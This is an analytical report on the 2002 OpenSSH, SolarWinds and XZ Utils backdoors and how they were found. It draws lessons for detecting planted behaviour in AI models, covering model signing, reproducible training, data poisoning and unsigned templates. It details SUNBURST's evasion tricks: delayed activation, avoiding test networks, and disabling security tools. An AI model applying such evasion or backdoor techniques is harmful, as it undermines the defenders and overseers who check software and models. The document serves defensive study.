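A check designed to detect altered files caught an earlier backdoor in OpenSSH. Isosceles' *OpenSSH Backdoors* (2024) recounts that in 2002, attackers replaced several OpenSSH source archives on the project's server with backdoored copies. The FreeBSD operating system had already stored checksums for the genuine archives, and its build tools automatically checked downloads against them. The checksums didn't match, and a developer raised the alarm. The attackers could have avoided this by waiting for a new release and replacing the archive and its published checksum at the same time.

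We can say in advance what FreeBSD's check covers. A matching checksum means that the archive is the same one FreeBSD recorded earlier, although that archive may already have been malicious. Nobody can specify the coverage of incidental detection. A month without complaints about sshd may mean that nothing is wrong, or that nobody happened to be benchmarking on an idle machine. An assurance case can use a matching checksum as evidence for a narrow claim, but it can make little use of a month without complaints.

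Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* describes two earlier discoveries. In 2018 a warning about outdated code led to the discovery of malicious code in event-stream, a JavaScript package, which was clearly incidental. The second discovery is harder to classify. In 2021 a customer of Codecov, a software-testing company, noticed that one of the company's scripts did not match its checksum. Checksums exist to detect altered files, but the discovery still depended on a customer checking.

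Valgrind's part in the XZ case is similarly mixed. It is designed to catch memory errors and it caught one, but its role in finding the backdoor was incidental because the people who read its output were looking for bugs. They wanted the errors to stop, and once version 5.6.1 stopped them, they had no obvious reason to keep investigating. Freund, by contrast, was investigating processor use to learn why an idle machine was busy, rather than to make sshd faster, and nobody offered him an easy explanation that might have ended his search.

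Valgrind and Freund's curiosity both contributed to the discovery. Freund says he might not have found the backdoor on his second attempt if the Valgrind warning had not already made him think something strange was going on. The discovery began by accident, but once he was suspicious, he searched as deliberately as any security researcher would have.

### Openness or luck

People immediately disagreed about what the discovery meant for open source. The headline of 404 Media's *The Xz Backdoor Highlights the Vulnerability of Open Source Software* also mentions "Its Strengths". The Open Source Security Foundation, quoted in ITPro's *We got lucky*, credited the quick discovery to the nature of open source and "the diligence and oversight of the community". It added that staged releases had kept the backdoored versions from spreading widely.

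Open source helped Freund find the backdoor. He had no connection with XZ, yet he could rebuild the library, compare the tarball with the repository, and publish his findings without asking permission. With a closed product, he could have measured the same delay but would have had to ask the vendor to explain it. If someone like Jia Tan had been answering the vendor's support requests, Freund might have received a convincing explanation and a faster version. Staged releases also helped, because they put new code first on the machines of developers, who are more likely than most users to run a profiler.

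Freund is not entirely pessimistic. He argues on the podcast that few projects offer an attacker access to so many machines, and he estimates that OpenSSH depends on about ten libraries. He expects people to examine these more closely. He also says developers have caught other attempted backdoors over the years, at an earlier stage.

Others attribute the discovery to luck. *what we know about the xz utils backdoor* (2024) credits "sheer luck and Freund's careful eye", and Przymus and Durieux call it a stroke of luck. Freund himself commented on LWN that it "really required a lot of coincidences". His machine was idle with its speed boost off, which made the bursts of activity longer. Bots kept triggering the slow code. He also remembered a warning he had suppressed a month earlier.

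The best evidence for luck is that Freund had already failed once to find the backdoor. He had the same skills in February, and the source code was just as open, but he ran out of time. The hidden files were also public in the repository for almost five weeks, but Isosceles notes that nobody noticed the payload there until Freund had detected it in a running program.

Openness let Freund turn a suspicion into proof, but it doesn't explain why he became suspicious. The foundation's point about staged releases is stronger than its point about community oversight, because distributions do hold packages back on purpose. But this only gives people more time to find a backdoor, and 5.6.0 had already reached Debian's "testing" version. In an assurance case, open source code would support the claim that outsiders can investigate a component, but the claim that they would have found a backdoor by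 now needs separate evidence.

### How it might have gone otherwise

Isosceles suggests that the backdoor could have gone undetected for a long time if it had not caused a delay and the attackers had been slightly less pushy. The delay did not help the attackers, and Freund doubts that most people would have noticed it, since an open web browser also uses a fair amount of processor time. Planted behaviour in a neural network would normally cause no delay, because the network does the same arithmetic per token whatever its weights are.

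Freund, like Beaumont, suspects that systemd's planned change hurried the attackers. He thinks this may be why they released a slow version, and he gives such "prospective security work" some of the credit for the discovery. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The first malicious commit dates from 22 January, around the time of the earliest known mentions of the change, so at least some of the preparation probably began without that pressure. As someone replying to Freund's disclosure noted, the developer who proposed the change in February also gave a reason other than security, which was to shrink the system image that Linux loads at start-up.

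If the backdoor had been found later, it would have reached far more machines. Przymus and Durieux think the attackers were aiming for Red Hat 9.4, due at the end of April. In DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), Tobie Langel estimates that compromising such a common component opens backdoors in hundreds of millions of devices.

If the backdoor had spread to more machines, more people would have had slow logins, and someone would probably have traced the delay eventually. But by then the attackers could have used the backdoor to install other ways into important servers, and removing XZ 5.6 would not have closed them. A complaint about slow logins might also have gone first to Jia Tan, who had fixed the Valgrind errors in five days and could have tried to fix the delay too.

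A change to systemd could have stopped the attack without anyone discovering it. The change made systemd's library load liblzma only when it needed to compress or decompress something, so sshd would no longer have loaded the backdoor at start-up. The slow code ran only inside sshd, so Freund's clue would have disappeared too. The backdoor would have remained in liblzma, inactive and possibly undiscovered, while Jia Tan continued to maintain the project.

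The protection would have had gaps. Distributions would first have had to adopt the new version of systemd, and stable ones often keep old versions for years. Lennart Poettering, systemd's lead developer, also warned that libselinux, a security library, brings liblzma into many programs, including sshd. However, libselinux did not do this on the few systems checked in the reply to Freund's disclosure. According to the same reply, one of the other routes into sshd would have loaded liblzma too late for this backdoor to work, although the attackers could have designed a different backdoor.

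### The backdoors nobody found

People can only study the backdoors that someone has discovered, and these are not a random sample. Suppose attackers plant N backdoors and people find each one with probability p. The expected number of known backdoors is N × p, which is one if N is 1 and p is 100%, but also if N is 100 and p is 1%. Without an independent estimate of p, one known backdoor shows little more than that N is at least one.

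The selection also makes known backdoors unrepresentative of all backdoors. If there were ten careless backdoors, each with a 50% chance of discovery, and ten careful ones, each with a 2% chance, people would on average find five of the careless ones and 0.2 of the careful ones. About 96% of the known backdoors would be careless, although half of all the backdoors were careful. Someone who studied only the known cases might conclude that attackers are nearly always careless.

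We should therefore be wary of taking comfort from the backdoor's sloppy engineering or how quickly people found it. Isosceles observes that developers found both the 2002 and the 2024 attacks on OpenSSH fairly soon, and suggests that attackers have less room for error with such a widely used target. This may be true, but an attack that takes fifteen years to find would not yet be among the known attacks.

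Some planted faults may never be recorded as attacks, even after someone finds them. Isosceles discusses "bugdoors", which are deliberately planted bugs that look like ordinary programming mistakes. A developer who finds one will probably fix it and move on. Both attacks on OpenSSH used an obvious backdoor instead. That could be because reliable exploits for server bugs are difficult to write, or because people don't recognise bugdoors when they see them.

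None of this shows that there are many undiscovered backdoors. Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft who appeared on the podcast with Freund, asked how many others people had missed, but had no way to answer. One way to estimate p is to plant harmless backdoors and count how many a particular check finds. The estimate would apply only to that check and to backdoors like the planted ones, and a real attacker may choose a different kind.

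## The SolarWinds compromise compared

In December 2020, just over three years before Freund's discovery, the security company FireEye found a backdoor in Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor and manage their networks. Orion's maker, SolarWinds, had unknowingly compiled the backdoor into the program, then signed the software and sent it to customers. WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* attributes the attack to hackers believed to work for the SVR, a Russian intelligence service.

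The SolarWinds attackers broke in from outside and had to hide from the developers whose product they were altering, whereas Jia Tan was XZ's co-maintainer. Customers still received the malicious code much as XZ users did, in a routine update from a supplier they trusted.

### From the break-in to a signed update

Nobody has established exactly when the attackers got in. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* traced the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gave the date as 4 September. Four months later, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* revised this, putting the attackers inside the company's systems at least nine months before October 2019, or by about January of that year. The company could not determine how they got in, but it considers the most likely routes to be an unknown flaw in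 another company's product, password guessing and a deceptive email.

The attackers used the time to study SolarWinds. They stole login details, read staff email and seem to have copied Orion's source code. In October 2019 they inserted test code, without the backdoor, into an Orion release. SolarWinds shipped that release to customers, and there is no report that anyone noticed the test code. The attackers had confirmed that altered code could pass through the company's whole release process.

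The attackers inserted the backdoor from 20 February 2020, using a program that investigators later found on one of SolarWinds' build servers, the machines that compile Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, named after this program, explains how it worked. Once a second, SUNSPOT checked whether Microsoft's build tool was running. If it was, SUNSPOT read the tool's memory to see which product it was compiling. If the product was Orion, SUNSPOT backed up a source file called *InventoryManager.cs* and replaced it with a version containing the backdoor. The compiler then built the backdoor into Orion. When the build ended, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

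The attackers never changed SolarWinds' source code repository, so a developer could have read every line of Orion's code there without finding the backdoor. The attackers replaced a source file on the build server with a malicious version only while a build was running, then restored the genuine file.

A failed build would have exposed the attackers, because developers investigate failed builds. SUNSPOT therefore calculated a fingerprint of the original file and replaced the file only if it was the exact version the attackers had prepared for. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings about their code. They had a way to stop SUNSPOT safely, since shutting it down mid-swap could have left the altered file behind.

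Security software might have caught SUNSPOT, which was an unauthorised program running on a company server. But Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, quoted in SC Media's *Sunspot malware scoured servers for SolarWinds builds that it could weaponize*, said companies often leave such software off build servers because it can slow builds down.

SolarWinds then signed the backdoored software. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes one backdoored file with a valid signature dated 24 March 2020, and SolarWinds signed several more backdoored updates by the end of May. As with XZ, the signatures were genuine and correctly identified the files' source. In June the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, leaving the company less to find, but customers who had installed the updates still had the backdoor.

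### How SUNBURST stayed quiet

The backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, compared the current date with the date on its own file and stopped unless 12 to 14 days had passed, with the exact threshold picked at random. An administrator who tested the update on a spare machine for a week would have seen nothing wrong. On a working network, the delay also made it less obvious that the update was the cause of any problem, because other things would have changed in the meantime.

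SUNBURST then checked whether the machine belonged to a domain in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's computers and accounts. It ran only if the machine did, so it stayed inactive on most home computers and isolated test machines. It also stopped if the domain's name contained certain strings, which included "test", "solarwinds", "lab.local" and "swdev.local", according to an analysis published by Google Cloud. The analysts suspect that the attackers were trying to avoid SolarWinds' internal networks. If so, SolarWinds could have tested the finished product on those networks for months without seeing the backdoor act.

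SUNBURST next checked for security tools by comparing the machine's running programs, services and drivers with lists of antivirus and analysis software. If it found a listed program or driver, it stopped and tried again later. It disabled listed services by changing their settings. The lists contained only hashes of the names, so FireEye had to guess names until the hashes matched, and at first could identify only some of the tools.

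If all these checks passed, SUNBURST contacted the attackers by looking up a name under an internet domain they controlled. This name included the victim's domain name in encoded form, so the attackers could see whose network they had reached. Some replies made SUNBURST shut down permanently. Others directed it to a server that could send it commands, for example to run a program, delete files or restart the machine. The messages imitated those that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds, and the attackers hid the commands among the identification codes in ordinary-looking data.

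Running these commands was the payload, and the trigger was the attackers' reply. A defender could have met all the earlier conditions by putting Orion on a suitable machine without the listed tools and waiting two weeks. The defender could not have produced the reply, but could have seen SUNBURST contact the attackers, which it had to do before they could reply. The XZ backdoor gave no such sign, because its commands arrived in what looked like ordinary login attempts.

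SUNBURST's trigger was also easier to take over. FireEye's description of the commands includes compression and simple scrambling but no signature, so control depended largely on who owned the domain. In mid-December 2020, Microsoft and its partners seized the domain and used it to send SUNBURST a signal to shut down. Defenders could not have taken over XZ's backdoor this way, because triggering it required the attacker's private key.

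### From a second phone to the whole product

Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two committees of the US House of Representatives how his company found SUNBURST. In late November 2020, FireEye's staff looked into an alert about an employee's account. Someone had registered a second phone to receive the codes that employees need, along with a password, to log in. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, so this one would have been easy to dismiss. Staff followed it up and learned that the employee had not registered the phone, so an intruder must have been using the account.

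Over the following weeks, more than 100 employees investigated almost around the clock. On 8 December FireEye announced that attackers, probably working for a government, had broken in and accessed the tools it uses to test customers' security. It still did not know how they had got in. Mandia says the investigators then "exhausted virtually every investigative lead", which led them to examine one of the company's SolarWinds servers. They decided to decompile all of their SolarWinds software, turning it back into something close to source code, and search it for an implant. They found the malicious code, told SolarWinds on 12 December and published their findings the next day.

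The phone alert was designed to catch stolen accounts, and it worked. It led to SUNBURST only incidentally, because it responded to something the intruders did after they had already got in. If they had used the account without adding a phone, or had left FireEye alone, the backdoor might have lasted much longer. But FireEye's investigators then deliberately took Orion apart to look for an implant, though they had no specific evidence of one. Few other SolarWinds customers could have done this, since FireEye employed professional malware analysts.

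### The missed chances of 2020

At least three other organisations had already seen signs of the attack. The US Justice Department was the first, according to reporting excerpted in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023). In late May 2020 the department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial of Orion. It asked the security firm Mandiant for help and also brought in Microsoft. The investigators suspected that hackers had broken into that particular server, possibly through a vulnerability in Orion, but SolarWinds' engineers searched their code and found none. The investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating in July without having explained the traffic, and the department bought Orion a month later.

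Mandiant belonged to FireEye, so the company that found the backdoor in December had been called in to investigate its effects about six months earlier. A lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation for the failure. The investigators seem to have asked the wrong question. A vulnerability is normally a mistake in a program's source code, and engineers look for one by examining that code. SUNBURST was deliberate and was absent from the source code that SolarWinds kept, so the engineers could have searched their repository perfectly and still missed it.

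The security firm Volexity came across the attack that summer while investigating a break-in at a think tank. According to its account, which a reader quotes in the comments under Schneier's post, Volexity concluded that the infection had probably come through the SolarWinds server, but could not tell whether the attackers had used an unknown flaw or some other way in. Someone had restarted the machines several times before Volexity arrived, which erased evidence from their memory. Volexity felt unable to report the break-in to SolarWinds because it did not fully understand what had happened.

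Palo Alto Networks, another security company, got the clearest warning. Its research team, Unit 42, says that on 29 September one of the company's Orion servers looked up the attackers' domain. On 5 October the server downloaded a malicious program, which the company's security software blocked before it could run. Staff isolated the server, confirmed that the company had lost no data and informed SolarWinds. They thought the incident was isolated until news of the wider compromise broke in December.

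Other networks probably recorded similar evidence without anyone acting on it. When Unit 42 searched its records of internet lookups after the disclosure, it found requests for the attackers' domain in every month from April to November, with a peak in July. The April start fits SUNBURST's built-in delay, since a backdoor signed on 24 March could not have contacted the domain before early April. Nobody had publicly identified the domain as malicious until December.

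SolarWinds has acknowledged two customer reports that may have been related to SUNBURST. It investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, and these details match the Justice Department's case. It says the second came in November. Palo Alto Networks says it contacted SolarWinds at the time of the October attack, so either one of these dates is imprecise or there was a third report.

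Experts disagreed about whether SolarWinds should have found the backdoor at this point. Oliver Tavakoli of the security company Vectra told SC Media that SolarWinds had probably received hundreds of customer inquiries during this period, and that investigations of such complex software often end without an explanation. Brandon Hoffman of Netenrich thought the company should have detected SUNBURST if the two reports were connected to it, but said outsiders could not know how far the company had investigated.

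Tavakoli is right that two unexplained reports among hundreds do not look like a pattern, but these two were unusually good. The Justice Department and Palo Alto Networks had each traced the trouble to a server running Orion, and so had Volexity, which never told SolarWinds. Together, the three findings would have made an isolated break-in much harder to believe. Mandia told the committees that companies hesitate to share information about break-ins because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. He suggested a confidential system modelled on the one US pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems without punishment.

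### The two attacks side by side

| | SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | XZ Utils, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry route | Break-in from outside, by an unknown method | More than two years of contributions, leading to co-maintainer status |
| Where the malicious code was | In one source file on the build server, only during compilation | In test files in the repository, with the instructions for unpacking them only in the release tarball |
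| Signature | Valid, from a company that did not know about the backdoor | Valid, from Jia Tan, who did |
| Dormancy | 12 to 14 days, then still inactive on test networks or near certain security tools | No waiting period, but inactive unless the login server started in the normal way |
| Type of trigger | Reply from a domain the attackers controlled | Command signed with the attackers' private key |
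| First known anomaly | Unusual traffic from a Justice Department server, late May 2020 | Valgrind memory errors, about 27 February 2024 |
| Anomaly that led to the discovery | Second phone registered to a FireEye employee's account | Unexplained processor use on Freund's idle machine |
| Time from release to disclosure | About 264 days, counted from the signing on 24 March | 34 days, counted from version 5.6.0 |
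| Reach | Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it, and the attackers hacked fewer than 100 | Mainly development and test versions of Linux distributions, with no known use |

SolarWinds says that at most 18,000 customers could have downloaded an affected version, though news reports have often given this as the number of victims. Some customers never installed it, and others ran Orion on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers. The company estimated from a sample of lookup data that fewer than 100 customers were hacked. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but Mandia also testified that dozens of organisations were breached and thousands more became vulnerable. Neither SolarWinds figure includes victims whom the same attackers reached without using Orion.

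Customers who kept Orion off the internet were safe from SUNBURST even though they didn't know it was there. An assurance case for one of their networks could have included the claim that Orion could not contact anything outside the network, with the firewall's settings as evidence. That claim is much easier to support than the claim that Orion contained no backdoor, and it would have been enough against SUNBURST. A firewall would have helped less against the XZ backdoor, because a login server has to accept connections from somewhere.

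SUNBURST remained undisclosed for nearly eight times as long as XZ's backdoor, but this is weak evidence in favor of open source. XZ's backdoor caused memory errors and slow logins, whereas SUNBURST ran without obvious faults. Freund also found XZ's backdoor before most distributions had adopted it, so the 34 days before disclosure give little indication of how long it would have survived in ordinary use. With only two cases, luck could also account for most of the difference.

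### Intruders, insiders and closed source

The SolarWinds attackers were outsiders whom developers would have removed at once if they had noticed them, so they took great care to prevent failed builds and compiler warnings. Jia Tan, a dishonest insider, could risk some visible faults because other people brought their questions to Jia Tan and usually accepted the answers. Stricter control over access to SolarWinds' build servers might have kept the intruders out, but such control would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was authorised to make XZ's releases.

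The SolarWinds case also complicates the lesson from XZ that reporting a problem works only if the maintainer is honest, because the Justice Department's investigators went to honest engineers and still got no useful answer. An honest maintainer is of limited help if they wrongly believe that the product matches its source code. Someone would have had to check that belief, for instance by recompiling Orion on a separate, clean machine.

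Freund could compare XZ's tarball with its public repository, but FireEye had no source code for Orion and had to work from the compiled program. This made the search harder but not impossible, because Orion uses Microsoft's .NET, whose programs can decompile into quite readable code. CrowdStrike shows part of SUNBURST's source next to a nearly identical decompiled version. Thousands of customers had the backdoor on their own servers for months and could have decompiled it into fairly readable code, but they had no particular reason to look.

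For a learned component, the equivalent of FireEye's search would be to examine the finished weights for planted behaviour. In Orion's decompiled code, an analyst could see that an inventory-update routine also started a program that disabled security services, which it had no legitimate reason to do. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, even if they strongly suspect that something was planted.

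### Where the investigations stopped

In both cases, most of the time between release and disclosure came after someone had noticed a problem. The Justice Department saw unusual traffic about 65 days after SolarWinds signed the file, and FireEye's disclosure came about 200 days later. For XZ, the first Valgrind errors appeared about three days into the 34 days between release and disclosure. If the anomalies had appeared earlier, that would have saved little time unless people had also investigated them differently.

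The failed investigations stopped for understandable reasons. Palo Alto Networks wanted to know whether its network was safe, and it was. Fedora's developers, similarly, had only wanted to get rid of the Valgrind errors. Volexity had lost evidence, and the Justice Department's investigators had already asked the people who knew Orion best. In each case the immediate problem was over or the obvious leads had run out, but nobody had found the cause, whereas Freund and FireEye continued until they had identified the malicious code.

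FireEye needed more than 100 people for weeks to investigate one anomaly, and a company with hundreds of odd reports a year could not do this for each one. Such a company could at least keep a list of the anomalies it had closed without finding a cause, and compare that list with other companies' lists. A reader would learn more from an assurance case with the statement "customers reported 40 anomalies, and we traced 37 to their causes" than from one with the statement that nobody had found a backdoor, because the reader could ask about the other three anomalies.

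For a language model, such a list would probably be much longer. Users see strange answers every day, most of them ordinary errors, and developers can seldom trace an answer to the training examples that caused it. A strange answer caused by planted behaviour could easily go unexplained too.

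## Trusted contributors, signatures and reproducible builds

Most organisations don't have the resources to investigate every anomaly, and by the time an anomaly appears, the malicious code is already running. After XZ, many people therefore proposed earlier controls, most commonly vetting contributors, signing releases, and independently rebuilding software to check that it matches its source code.

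### Vetting contributors

The simplest vetting establishes who someone is. Before Debian accepts a new maintainer's cryptographic key, existing maintainers meet the person and check an identity document. Lins and colleagues suggest that open-source projects could require similar proof, perhaps through the EU's electronic identity scheme, when they promote a contributor to maintainer. This would link the account to a person a court could hold responsible, but it would not reveal that person's intentions. Lins and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can steal an identity, or bribe or blackmail its owner. Publishing names could also endanger people who write privacy tools that their governments dislike.

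Researchers have also looked for malicious contributors in public records of their activity. For *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) collected GitHub and Git data for XZ and 19 other projects that systemd directly or indirectly depends on. Nealon first searched for people who had started merging their own changes without anyone else's review less than two years after their first contribution, then for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits but had been active for less than 20% of its history. Both searches excluded anyone whose first commit was more than four years old.

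Out of about 2,000 people, each search returned four. Jia Tan was on both lists, and Nealon found innocent explanations for the other five people:

| Contributor | Unreviewed merges of own changes | Time until the first one | Share of commits | Share of project's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan | 24 | 10 months | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| A, who took over after meeting the former maintainer | 43 | 2 months | 6.9% | 4.7% |
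| B, a long-term contributor with a new email address | 7 | 7 months | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| C, who shares an employer's email domain with the maintainer | 3 | 20 months | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| D, a listed maintainer with a corporate address | Not flagged | Not flagged | 7.2% | 16.7% |
| E, a listed maintainer and long-term contributor | Not flagged | Not flagged | 18.4% | 18.3% |

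Six people are few enough to investigate. The search for unreviewed merges could also have flagged Jia Tan in time, since Jia Tan first merged such a change in December 2022, 14 months before the backdoored release. But five of the six were false alarms, about one for every four projects. At that rate, a search of 10,000 similar projects would flag about 2,500 innocent people, and investigators would have to clear each of them.

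Flagging only those on both lists would leave two people, Jia Tan and Contributor A. Contributor A had merged more unreviewed changes than Jia Tan and had started sooner. To clear Contributor A, Nealon had to go beyond the activity data and rely on the meeting with the former maintainer and a company website that confirmed where A worked.

Nealon designed the searches around what people already knew about Jia Tan, so finding Jia Tan was not a real test of them. The searches found no new attacker, either because these projects had none or because other attackers behave differently. An attacker who knew about the searches could have a second account approve the changes, or wait. The same searches run today would miss Jia Tan, whose first commit is now more than four years old.

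*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) compares Jia Tan mainly with Lasse Collin. Jia Tan's edits changed an average of 132 lines per file, compared with 47 for Collin's, and the final malicious commits came at unusual hours. The researchers also sorted Jia Tan's GitHub issues by writing style, using an algorithm that divides texts into a chosen number of groups. The issues separated best into two groups, which the researchers take as a hint that two people shared the account.

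This study can't provide a false-alarm rate because it has no wider group of innocent contributors. One would also expect large edits from someone who commits volunteers' finished translations, and Jia Tan sometimes made harmless commits at odd hours too. The algorithm always returns the number of groups its user requests, and one person may write differently when announcing a change than when answering a complaint. Welsh and colleagues present the analysis as a reason for more research, not as a finished detector.

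Przymus and Durieux think that behaviour like Jia Tan's is often indistinguishable from that of a keen, skilled volunteer. Practitioners at an industry meeting, summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), likewise knew of no reliable way to detect malicious commits. Some pointed out that newcomers have not yet built a reputation, so lacking one is not a sign of bad intent.

Vetting contributors would not have stopped the SolarWinds attackers, who altered code on a build server without ever becoming contributors. The activity records of SolarWinds' developers would have contained no trace of the change. Models present a similar difficulty because much of the text that shapes them comes from people who never deal with the model's developer. And when a developer uploads a finished model as a few large files, there is hardly any recorded activity to search.

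### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show whether the signer knew the file contained a backdoor. The backdoored releases of XZ and Orion both had valid signatures, although Jia Tan knew about the backdoor in XZ and SolarWinds was unaware of the one in Orion.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, treats SolarWinds as a case of a leaked signing key and recommends certificates that expire quickly. Such certificates limit the damage from a stolen key, but they would not have helped with Orion, because SolarWinds itself signed the backdoored files in its normal release process.

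Lins and colleagues recommend transparency logs, which are public records of every release. A maintainer who found an unfamiliar entry would know that someone else was using their signing key. For XZ, the log would have shown two new releases by Jia Tan, which would not have raised suspicion because everyone expected them.

The coalition wants publishers to sign statements as well as files, for example that they trained a model on certain data or that it achieved a certain test score. A signature stops others from altering a statement but does not make it true. The coalition says users should decide whom to trust, and trust a publisher less after catching it in a false claim. This works for test scores, which others can measure again, but works badly for the claim that a model contains no planted behaviour, because users may never find out that the claim was false.

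### Signed models in 2026

If a developer unknowingly trains a backdoor into a model and then signs the model, the signature will still be valid. It does protect against someone replacing the model later, for example by breaking into the site that hosts it.

A few large publishers have adopted model signing. NVIDIA, the chip maker, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 (*Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA). The company follows a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), under which the publisher lists a fingerprint of each model file and signs the list. IBM signs its Granite models but labels the feature experimental. Google tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, in what OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) calls a prototype. Hugging Face's *Signing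 commits with GPG* explains how users can prove they made a particular commit on the site, which is a narrower guarantee.

A signature is of little use if nobody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that producers have begun to sign models, but that the signatures must still be checked manually when a server downloads a model. Computing time is not the obstacle, because calculating the fingerprint during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time in Kliukovkin's tests with 140 gigabytes of data, compared with 53% when it was calculated afterwards. Kliukovkin also warns that a signature verifies "provenance, not intent". An attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older model by the same publisher, and it would pass the check.

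Signatures may also cover only part of what runs. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign a model's weights but not the templates and settings that come with them, so attackers can change the unsigned parts. Signing and checking the whole package would have prevented the attack the paper demonstrates, but this practice is rare on open model hubs.

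The coalition advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with it before publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. Signing at both points would expose any change made in between, but a model backdoored during training would still have two valid signatures.

### Rebuilding Orion and XZ

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that more than 96% of the packages in one Debian release pass the project's tests for reproducible builds. If a second party rebuilds a package from its source code and the result matches the published file, that is good evidence that the published file came from that source code.

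This check would probably have worked for Orion. If SolarWinds had compiled its source code on a separate, clean machine, the compiled file would have lacked the backdoor and differed from the published one, because SUNSPOT, the program that swapped a source file during compilation, would not have been on that machine. SolarWinds would first have had to make Orion's build reproducible, since otherwise even a different timestamp could have caused the mismatch. Customers could not have run the check because they did not have the source code.

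Rebuilding the XZ package would have been falsely reassuring. The release tarball contained the malicious build instructions, so anyone who rebuilt Debian's package from it in the normal way would have reproduced the backdoor and confirmed that the package matched its source. A rebuild might still have failed to match by accident, because the backdoor was sometimes left out when many compilation steps ran at once, but someone would then have had to investigate the mismatch.

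Comparing the tarball with the repository would have revealed the altered build file, but along with many legitimate differences. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, calls auditing such differences across a whole distribution "hard and boring work for humans". He favours making tarballs reproducible, so that anyone can generate one from the repository and compare it with the published file. Legitimate generated files would then match, so an altered one would be easy to spot.

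Distributions could also avoid special tarballs. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository, and the researchers could not tell exactly where the code for nine of the packages came from.

Vincent Bernat objected on Debian's mailing list, in *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), that the attackers would have put this part of the backdoor in the repository too. Another developer was unsure how much the change would have helped, but replied that more people now build and test from the repository than from tarballs. Bernat is probably right that the attackers would have adapted, but they would have had to do it where Collin and others read changes. That is riskier than adding a file to an archive that hardly anyone compared with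 the repository. A comparison would not have flagged the code hidden in the test files, because that code was in the repository as well.

### Rebuilding a model

The closest equivalent for a model is to train it again from the same data and code, then compare the weights. The contrast between Orion and XZ carries over:

| What someone rebuilds | How the backdoor got in | Result of the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
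| Orion, from SolarWinds' repository | During compilation | Mismatch, which exposes the swap |
| XZ, from the release tarball | Through instructions in the tarball | Match, with the backdoor included |
| A model, from its training data and code | Someone edited the finished weights | Mismatch, but honest runs may also differ |
| A model, from its training data and code | Through poisoned training data | The new model learns the backdoor again |

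Even a developer, who has the data and computing power that outsiders usually lack, would have to pay for the training run twice. The weights might also differ even if nobody had tampered with them. Computers round the results of most calculations with fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order or on a different processor can give a slightly different total. Training involves a huge number of these calculations, and each step starts from the previous one's results, so small differences can grow. Developers can reduce the problem by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of the data, but anyone repeating the run would have to match all three.

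Liu and Tsai measured how hard it is to exactly rebuild the output of quantization, a far simpler step that stores a finished model's weights at lower precision. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and could assess 198. The original weights and other main inputs appeared to be available for 148. But none of the 198 recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, so none met Liu and Tsai's standard, which requires publishers to disclose every input. Someone may still be able to rebuild a file by guessing the environment correctly.

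Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight model files from four repositories. Using only the details on each model's description page and the publisher's own input files, they reproduced one exactly. The pages left out details that affected the weights. For example, a compiler may perform a multiplication and an addition as one operation or as two, which changes the rounding and therefore some of the stored numbers. Once Liu and Tsai supplied this compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on a standard Intel-type processor.

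Liu and Tsai had less success reproducing the calibration data, which are statistics about how much each weight matters. Producing these only requires running the finished model over some text. They used the same text and software version as the publisher, yet none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.0055%, but using the recalculated data changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights. Full training involves vastly more calculation and would probably be even harder for an outsider to repeat exactly.

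A verifier could accept a close match instead, but an attacker could then hide changes within the permitted difference. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary variation between computers. That is about 3 million weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model they used for most of these tests. Their statistical test also failed to detect a small edit aimed at particular weights. They therefore rely on exact rebuilding.

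To reduce the compute needed for an audit, a developer could save the weights at intervals and let an auditor rerun only some of the stretches in between. Liu and Tsai give a general rule for random spot checks. If someone has tampered with m units out of N, the number of checks needed for a fixed chance of detection grows in proportion to N/m. For example, if an insider altered 10 of the 10,000 stretches in a training run, an auditor would have to rerun about 2,600 for a 95% chance of including an altered one. If the insider had poisoned the data instead, rerunning stretches would not reveal it, because they would all reproduce correctly.

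### Checks that the checked party controls

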